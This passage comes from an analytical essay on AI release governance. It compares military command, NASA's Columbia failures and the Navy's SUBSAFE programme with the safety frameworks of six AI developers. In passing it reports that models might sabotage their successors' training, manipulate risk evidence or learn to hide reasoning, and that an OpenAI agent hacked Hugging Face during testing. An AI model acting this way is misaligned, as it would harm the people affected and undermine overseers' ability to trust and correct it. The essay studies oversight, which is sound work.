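Mattis's criticism of decision by board applies to a board that decides by majority vote, where each member can say after a bad launch that they cast only one vote, but not to a command collective, whose head can overrule everyone else in it. Petraeus's description would fit even a collective, since that too has one commander. Petraeus and King differ over whether "support" can include making decisions in the general's name. The U.S. Army is closer to King than Petraeus's words suggest, since its manual lets commanders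 delegate authority to their staff to decide and act for them in specified areas.

Some of the objection still applies, because the arithmetic is the same for a team with a leader. A team built on King's model could easily grow into the kind of headquarters Storr describes, particularly in a company where every department wants a seat.

A headquarters can also behave like a committee without voting. The staff argue among themselves, agree on something they can all accept and bring the commander a single recommendation. In the biology example, the staff might advise the executive in a paper that the remaining risk is acceptable with extra monitoring. The executive is free to refuse, but the paper gives the specialists' dissent half a sentence and omits the option of waiting. One remedy is to require the paper to include the best option the team rejected and the names of those who preferred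 it. This would take little extra work and would give the executive an alternative to consider.

The head of a collective is formally accountable for everything the deputies do, but whether that accountability is real depends on what the head controls. The head cannot check every test but can choose the deputies, set the limits of their authority and make sure that the biology deputy learns of changes to the identity checks. It is fair to judge the head on those things. If another department picked the deputies and the launch date was fixed before the tests began, the head is there mostly to take the blame.

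The distinction does not answer Smith's objection, because he objected to the sharing itself and not to boards. King quotes no reasons for the objection, so it is hard to say whether it would apply beyond the army. Freedman gives one reason that would, warning that involving everybody in a decision makes everybody complicit if they have underestimated the risks. After months of choosing thresholds, tests and filters together, a release team may have no member who can question the launch without questioning their own work. Putting a single executive in charge would not obviously help, since the people best placed to object would still work for that executive.

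## The case for an independent body that can refuse

The third position tries to avoid this problem by making safety review a check on command, done by people who neither prepared the launch nor work for the person who wants it. If its supporters are right, a review board should not be modeled on a general or a command team, however capable.

Supporters of an independent body base their argument on incentives. Even an honest and careful executive who is responsible for the launch date is worse off with every extra week of testing. Someone who loses nothing by a delay should therefore also have to agree that the launch is safe. The independent body only keeps management from being the sole judge of safety, and it doesn't have to be wiser than management to do that.

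### What the Columbia investigators recommended

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA's nominally independent safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch, but the shuttle programme paid for its own oversight. It bought safety services from NASA's space centres, and its budget affected how much of them it could buy. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

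After the foam strike, engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Programme managers refused because they had already decided that foam was a maintenance problem. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. They relied on a computer model meant for debris 400 times smaller. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting, and the safety staff at these discussions said very little. The investigators thought the safety staff were in an impossible position, since they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue with people who almost always had more information.

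The investigators recommended a technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. It would write the technical standards, and only it could grant waivers, which are permission to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

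The recommendation might have changed how the shuttle programme handled foam strikes. Two missions before Columbia's final flight, foam struck one of a shuttle's boosters, and the programme cleared the next flight by repeating its old assessments. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email. Under the recommendation, the technical authority would have had to rule that the foam was not an anomaly, or grant a waiver, before the programme could clear the next flight.

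The authority might have done so. NASA listed 4,222 critical items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and about three-quarters of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A new authority that inherited the list and kept approving the waivers would have made little difference.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again. NASA also set up an engineering and safety centre for independent testing, analysis and review. The centre can tell a programme that it is wrong, but that is a weaker power than withholding a waiver.

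### How SUBSAFE divides authority

The investigators took some of their ideas from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) explained the programme to a congressional committee. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 20 were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. The schedule had limited how many joints workers tested, which is the kind of influence the third position is meant to prevent.

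SUBSAFE deals only with whether a submarine can keep water out and recover if it floods. It divides authority within the Naval Sea Systems Command, the part of the Navy that builds and maintains ships.

| Who | What they control | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE programme manager | Cost, schedule and the work on the submarine | To put the submarine forward for certification |
| SUBSAFE technical authority | Technical standards and exceptions to them | An exception, or agreement to certify |
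| SUBSAFE safety and quality office | Audits and the running of the safety programme | Agreement to certify |
| The Navy's certifying official | Final approval | The certificate |
| Technical authority proposed for NASA | Standards, waivers and the definition of an anomaly | A waiver, or confirmation that the shuttle is ready |

Certifying a submarine starts with records. A welder signs a form for each weld, inspectors add their test results, and auditors check a sample of the work. If a record is missing, there is no basis for certification, however good the weld is. The technical authority and the safety office review the evidence, and the programme manager then presents it to the certifying official with representatives of both present. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. If the official approves, the submarine goes to sea for trials, and a second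 review follows before it can operate without restrictions.

Under SUBSAFE, nobody has to prove that a weld is bad, whereas the Columbia engineers had to prove that the wing was damaged. This difference in the burden of proof may matter as much as who holds the veto.

The safety office is independent of the programme manager but not of the Navy. For a submarine coming out of a major overhaul, the certifying official heads the directorate that contains the office. One official still signs the certificate, so the Navy has combined three possible refusals with a single accountable person. Petraeus could accept this arrangement and still hold to most of what he told King.

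By contrast, NASA (2003) found that the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, had built safety so thoroughly into its ordinary work that it needed no separate safety office. The programme manager and every relevant technical manager must agree to each critical decision. This looks a little like King's command collective, except that each specialist has a veto. But the Columbia investigators stressed that Naval Reactors separates technical authority and funding from programme management, so its example doesn't show that a team can do without independence.

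### What the safety record can show

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. From the start of SUBSAFE until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13.

The improvement is too large to attribute to luck, but it's hard to say how much of it came from the power to refuse. The Navy also changed its designs, materials, record-keeping and training, and the submarines of 1915 were far more primitive than nuclear ones. The safety office became independent only in 1985, so more than half of those 40 years came before the present division of authority. Sullivan, who led the office with final technical authority, was not a neutral witness.

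He acknowledged that reviews in the mid-1980s found people had become complacent and were starting to treat standards as goals. No certified submarine had sunk, so the problem did not show up in the count of losses. Audits by the new safety office helped expose it, which is probably better evidence for an independent check than the long run without a sinking.

The Columbia investigators also compared military and commercial launches. The Aerospace Corporation, which is free of schedule and cost pressure, verifies that rockets are ready before the US Air Force launches them. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The investigators credited the independent check with reducing errors, but the two kinds of launch may differ in other ways.

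### Who argues for this at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has adapted several forms of independent review from other industries to AI. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model common in banking. The people who build a product manage its risks, a second group supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works. The auditors report to the company's directors, so an executive can't quietly drop a bad finding. In the biology example, the auditors would ask whether one week gave the specialists enough time and whether the risk assessment reported their dissent fairly.

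None of these groups has a veto, though. The auditors inform the directors, who can then intervene. Three-quarters of the auditors in a large 2015 survey said their organisations used the model, but Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. It did not prevent past scandals, perhaps because companies applied it badly.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggested that an ethics board might be able to block or at least delay a release. A contract could bind the company to an outside board's decisions, but the company could still ignore them and pay for breaking the contract. At the time, the only ethics board that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The paper predicted that many companies would oppose such a powerful board because it would take power from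 them. It described ethics boards as an additional layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work others already do.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that the researchers who evaluate a model during training often built it, and may play down bad results without meaning to. Internal auditors could challenge their interpretation and check whether the company keeps its promise to pause when its safeguards are too weak. Schuett admitted that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI.

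The most detailed recent work, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), also stops short of a veto. It proposes that auditors examine models, the security and monitoring around them, and the company's own decision rules, including whether a release gate stops anything and who can override it. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits. The paper therefore also considers rapid reviews and continuous auditing. It connects internal auditing to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must make their directors or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate.

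The writers on AI are more cautious than the Columbia investigators. They mostly want someone independent to tell the directors the truth, while the directors keep the power to refuse a release.

### Timid, ill-informed or ignored

A body that can only refuse may refuse too often, because people will blame it for a harmful launch that it allowed but rarely for a useful one that it delayed. It may also refuse too rarely, because each refusal loses it goodwill and the company could abolish it. NASA's safety staff were timid in this second way.

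SUBSAFE reduces both dangers because its technical authority writes the standards, can approve an exception if the risk is acceptable as well as refuse one, and must answer for its decisions. At an AI developer, such an authority would control the biology threshold and the standard for the filter. If the filter didn't meet that standard, the executive would have to ask for an exception. The authority might grant one for a small group of users, or insist that the specialists get four weeks instead of one.

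Judging whether an AI model is safe to release would be harder than inspecting submarines, because engineers know what a sound weld looks like. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, testified in 2026 that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" (Lopatto, 2026). If nobody agrees on what a safe result looks like, a refusal becomes one opinion against another, and the executive usually has more data. An independent authority would therefore have to spend much of its time developing standards before its veto was of much use.

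An independent board also needs to know what the company is doing. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold information from an outside board, delay it or hide it in long documents. An internal board learns more, but managers or directors can disband it. The Navy keeps its reviewers informed by employing full-time experts inside the same command, though this makes them somewhat less independent. Part-time boards have more trouble staying informed. The AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had only two official meetings a year.

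Axon's board is also an example of a company ignoring its advisers. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned. Their resignations drew attention to the problem but left the company with almost no board to consult.

### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed AI systems before release. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had bypassed the board. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against the test. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported the investigation, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI's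 lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central, so the account remains disputed.

If the account is accurate, the joint board had no chance to refuse, however well informed or willing it was. Microsoft could run the model on its own service, so it could begin the test without anyone's approval. A submarine captain can't do the same, because the Navy will not let a submarine operate normally without a certificate. In 2002, a task force proposed a similar rule for NASA, under which an independent safety function would hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. The AI equivalent would be software that keeps a model away from users until the safety body enters its approval. When two companies can run the same model, both would need this software.

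A second dispute is about who decides whether a review is necessary. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that chief executive Sam Altman had misled her about whether the deployment safety board had to review a new model. Jurors saw her recorded deposition during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Particle.news, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer made the stronger claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one.

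OpenAI's lawyers rejected the lawsuit's allegations, and the jury sided with the company, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But Musk sued over OpenAI's alleged betrayal of its non-profit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati. Whoever is right, a veto is of little use if the person who wants to launch can also decide that the launch needs no review. The Columbia investigators anticipated this problem and proposed that the technical authority, not the shuttle programme, decide what counts as an anomaly.

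### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, a much greater power than blocking one release. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He was back within days, after a staff revolt and pressure from Microsoft and other backers, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts.

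The directors' reasons are still in dispute. In Lopatto's account of the trial, Toner said that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour led to the dismissal, not any single act. The India test was one of the warning signs, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and Sutskever both took part in the dismissal, so they had reason to defend it.

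Toner's testimony supports the objection that independent bodies are ill-informed. She learned about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the directors knowing little. Schuett, in a revised version of the paper on internal audit, treats the episode as a warning about what can happen when managers know much more than directors. He doubts that anyone can tell whether auditors would have changed the outcome.

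The reversal is stronger evidence that people can ignore such a body, even when its legal power is clear. Murati had herself complained about Altman, but she supported his return because she thought the company might fall apart without him. Employees and investors also had a lot to lose. The directors had given them one vague sentence about candour and no specific danger to weigh against those losses.

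The dismissal is a poor test of a release veto, though, because the directors were not trying to stop a launch. Holding back one model for a month would leave the chief executive and the Microsoft partnership in place, so it should provoke much less resistance. OpenAI has since given a committee of its directors oversight of major releases (OpenAI, 2025). But a long delay to a very valuable model could still unite staff and investors against whoever ordered it.

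Some of the directors who dismissed Altman had to resign afterwards. An independent body therefore needs protection for its members as well as a veto. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier would forbid a company to remove members because of what they decide. That would help against an angry chief executive, but at OpenAI much of the pressure came from employees and a major investor, who could threaten to leave or withdraw support without breaking such a rule.

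## Who decides on releases at AI developers

At six of the largest AI developers, managers make ordinary release decisions. The companies differ mainly in who advises those managers and who can overrule them.

Each company has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what must happen before a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's framework is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The table shows Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework as they stood in February 2025, and xAI's Risk Management Framework as of August 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026), so the older entries may be out of date.

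| Developer | Who drafts the assessment | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse | Who must be told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks | The board and the trust, promptly after approval |
| OpenAI | Staff, with review by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The committee, whenever it asks for reports |
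| Google DeepMind | Staff, who write a safety case | One or more internal councils | No separate body | Governments, if a serious risk remains unmitigated; no deadline |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No separate body | Those executives, before they decide |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body | The leadership team, before it decides |
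| xAI | Staff, with an owner for each main risk | No single approver named | No separate body | Law enforcement, immediately, if serious harm is imminent |

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak reasoning in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

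In the biology example, a staff member who shared the two specialists' worry could put it in the feedback, which the directors and trustees would read. That is better than half a sentence in a summary, but they would read it after the executives had decided, and the ordinary procedure doesn't require their agreement.

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024, when Anthropic published *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure there are enough resources to implement it.

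The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two signatories. If both have to approve, either could veto a release. The officer's veto would not be independent, since the officer is part of the company's management. A co-founder is probably harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind.

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. The Columbia investigators objected to a similar overlap of roles at the Johnson Space Center. Anthropic has partly addressed the problem by letting staff take complaints to an executive who does not report to the officer, and by requiring that at least one director receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct. It has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive.

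### Reports and releases run on different clocks

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers many models, so most releases do not get their own. If the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

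The public may not learn about a risky internal model until a month or more after staff begin using it. This delay matters because some of the risks the policy covers come from internal use. For example, a model that helps train its successor could sabotage the training.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the review before internal use. It also includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude may catch mistakes, but it belongs to the family of models being assessed. Anthropic warns in its policy that advanced systems may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that people should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

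### From a promise to a judgement

Anthropic's current policy gives the chief executive and the officer more discretion than the 2023 version did. According to GovAI, that first version set capability levels and the protections required at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level before those protections were in place. An executive who wanted to go ahead anyway would have had to get the policy changed.

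The February 2026 rewrite dropped this promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Otherwise, the executives weigh risks against benefits and explain their reasoning.

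This moves Anthropic towards individual command, because the old policy required some refusals that a person must now decide to make. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the complaints of one critic of the policy, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin also objects to a second, weaker document, the frontier compliance framework, which he says has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly, and Mowshowitz summarises his defence of both changes as a need for flexibility.

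Flexibility can also favour caution, because the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause when no rule requires it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a training delay of this kind in November. The old rule would be more useful when an executive does not want to pause.

### The trust and the argument about competitors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's closest equivalent to an independent body. Anthropic (2026) says the trust's members hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Yang Chen, of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the trustees can appoint a majority of the company's directors and remove those they appointed.

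Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These rules address the complaint that independent bodies are poorly informed, which was a large part of the trouble at OpenAI in November 2023.

The trust can block a decision to go ahead in one situation. Anthropic's executives may conclude that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but that Anthropic's own model adds little because competitors pose the same danger anyway. If this argument, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

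In the biology example, the executives' choice of argument changes who has to agree to the release, even though the model and the filter stay the same. They could argue that the filter keeps the danger low, and the chief executive and the officer would then decide. If they argued instead that a rival's model already gives the same help to someone trying to grow a pathogen, the directors and the trustees would have to agree.

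That gives the executives a mild reason to prefer the first argument. They also seem to judge, at least at first, how large a role the comparison with competitors plays. Murati and Altman had a similar dispute over who decides whether a launch needs review. At Anthropic the trustees receive the report anyway and could object that the executives had chosen the wrong procedure, but the decision would already have been made.

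OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it confirms the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Anthropic's conditions also cover who must agree, which seems the better protection against wishful thinking.

The trust's greatest power is still its power over the directors, which is hard to use in a dispute about a single model. The company's planned share listing may make it harder. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on this unusual structure. New shareholders would have the same reasons to resist a long delay as the investors who wanted Altman back.

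### OpenAI's advisers and its committee of directors

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from across the company, reads the staff's reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and recommends a course of action to the company's leadership. Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

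The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The leadership can act without the group, and the framework makes explicit that the group cannot "filibuster". This addresses Mattis's worry that boards are slow, because the chief executive never has to wait for this one. But the group's influence therefore depends on whether the chief executive wants its advice. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also had a fast track that let staff ask the group to handle a report urgently if a risk was developing quickly.

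If OpenAI's group splits four to three over the biology results, the chair can decide what the group will recommend, and the chief executive can then ignore the recommendation. Up to this point, OpenAI's arrangement is individual command with advisers, and Petraeus would have little objection to it.

OpenAI is different because of its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee can review the leadership's decisions and ask for any reports it needs, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay releases in September 2024. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general recorded a somewhat stronger power, to halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the non-profit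 foundation that controls the company. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and can observe meetings of the company's board but is not a member of it.

This veto is broader than the one Anthropic's trust has, because it applies whatever argument the executives use. But OpenAI's model launches unless the committee steps in, whereas a submarine stays in port until the technical authority and the safety office agree that it can go to sea. The directors therefore have to learn of a problem in time and then decide to challenge the chief executive. NASA's safety staff, who could in theory have objected too, show how easily people in that position stay quiet.

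### The other four

Google DeepMind uses internal councils. When a model nears a dangerous level of ability, staff prepare a response plan. Before general release, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's February 2025 framework named three councils that might approve the plan, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. It allowed general release only after the "appropriate" governance body had found the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

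An outsider can't easily tell from this wording who would answer for a bad release. It lists the councils using "such as" and "and/or", so even the body that decides may vary. The arrangement may be clear inside Google, but as described publicly it comes close to the problem of many hands.

Microsoft's framework is much simpler. Staff assess the model before and after adding safeguards, and recommend release if they think the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, accept or reject the recommendation. Allowing delegates to decide weakens accountability a little, since the person who signs may rank some way below the executive the public would hold responsible.

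Meta's research and product teams assess a model with help from reviewers in other fields, and a leadership team can approve it, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's framework assigns a "risk owner" to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It is more specific about halts than releases, and provides for a temporary full shutdown if keeping a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

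### What METR found at Anthropic

Written rules cannot show whether the people who apply them judge well. The best outside evidence of how well they judge comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and almost all of it concerns Anthropic.

METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, it found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. An outside reviewer with no power to refuse a release could therefore still get the company to change its reasoning, although more than two months had passed.

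*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, examined a different argument. Anthropic had concluded that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

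The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The decision to keep using the models may have been correct, but the same process might have led to the same decision if the models had been dangerous. Models are quickly becoming more capable, so the reason for the reviewers' agreement will probably not last.

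Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Confidence in the review still depends partly on how Anthropic chose to use these powers.

### What outsiders cannot see

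The terms had improved by October 15, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the company would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. The arrangement is somewhat like the Navy's practice of placing reviewers inside the organisation they check, and it carries the same risk to their independence.

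Better access did not let the public see much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and describe many of them in general terms. Still, readers have little means of checking METR's conclusions.

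In the October review, too, examples withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's staff see more of the report than the public does. Since July, the company has had to share the complete report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with the rest of its regular staff. Before that, all regular staff were supposed to get the complete report. Internal feedback goes to the directors and trustees, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish it. An outsider therefore wouldn't know whether half the specialists had argued against a release, or whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had ever refused one.

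Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, more access will help reviewers form an opinion, but they still won't be able to audit a release decision as they would a set of accounts.

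### A threshold that was hard to call

The clearest recent test of Anthropic's procedure concerned automated research. The policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. One way to meet it is if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, AI's own contribution is a plausible major cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. If models normally improve by a factor of nine in a year, twice that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Someone has to estimate the normal rate, the present rate and the reason for the difference, and competent people can disagree about all three.

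METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that these models had already crossed it. Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold on July 8, partly to make clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

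On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

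The distinction affects who can check the decision. The policy requires a full outside review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether that requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has. The trust could resolve this by requesting a review, which is a good reason for it to have that power.

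Outside review also comes late, so for now it mostly informs the next decision. METR's review of the July models came out 113 days after July 15 and four days before the date on the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2. When a full review is compulsory, the policy calls for public comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report, but the reviewer receives it after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete such reviews before the directors and trustees consider a report.

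### Small lapses and larger ones

In October 2024, Anthropic also admitted several failures to follow its first policy exactly. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it made the next version of the policy more flexible.

The August 2026 report disclosed more serious problems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic had also let its grading process influence models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning.

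To Anthropic's credit, the public knows about these problems. But a chief executive's signature on a report does not prevent them, because they come from choices that engineers make months earlier. A third party is supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The check covers only procedure, so a company could pass with a badly reasoned assessment that reached the right people on time.

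OpenAI's practice is harder to judge. In August 2026 it said it would slow the development of its models after one of its agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. It also delayed a release, citing safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that in the same month OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of its framework's two danger levels, while a wide release stayed on track. A Critical rating still allows a release if the safeguards are strong enough.

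These episodes show that OpenAI's process can delay releases. Who decided on a delay matters most to the argument about command, but an announcement doesn't reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, the chief executive wanted it anyway or the directors insisted.

### Which model each developer resembles

Microsoft is the closest to individual command, since staff recommend and an executive decides. Anthropic is also close, but two people decide instead of one, and there is an independent veto for one kind of argument. The second signature is a real difference from what the generals wanted, but both signatories are senior managers with much the same interests.

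OpenAI also has one person who makes the day-to-day decisions. On paper, though, it has the strongest independent veto of the six, because its committee of directors can halt any release. Whether it counts as individual command or as an independent veto depends on how willing the committee is to use that power. A committee that had never used it might still be effective, or it might just be reluctant to object.

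Google DeepMind and Meta come closest to a command collective, but only in the loose sense that a group of senior people decides together. Their frameworks describe no equivalent of King's commander and no deputies who train and rehearse as a team, so "management committee" would be a more accurate name. xAI's risk owners resemble King's deputies in that each has their own area, but the framework doesn't identify the commander they report to.

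These classifications come mostly from official rules, which don't reliably show how people work together. King found shared decision-making even in the British Army, which defines command as an individual's authority. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer may likewise rely on a close team of evaluators who settle most questions before a report reaches them. The Danish commanders described joint decisions as their own, and an AI company's framework, written partly to show the public who is in charge, would also tend to present joint decisions as one person's.

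## Whether a board takes too long

Mattis's warning that the enemy will dance around a board assumes that the enemy keeps moving while the board talks. A general can usually assume this, but an AI developer can't, because a delay that does little harm before a launch may be disastrous once an agent has got into somebody else's server.

### Minutes, weeks and minutes again

In combat the useful time is often minutes or hours. McChrystal's forces sometimes missed the chance to act while they waited for his approval.

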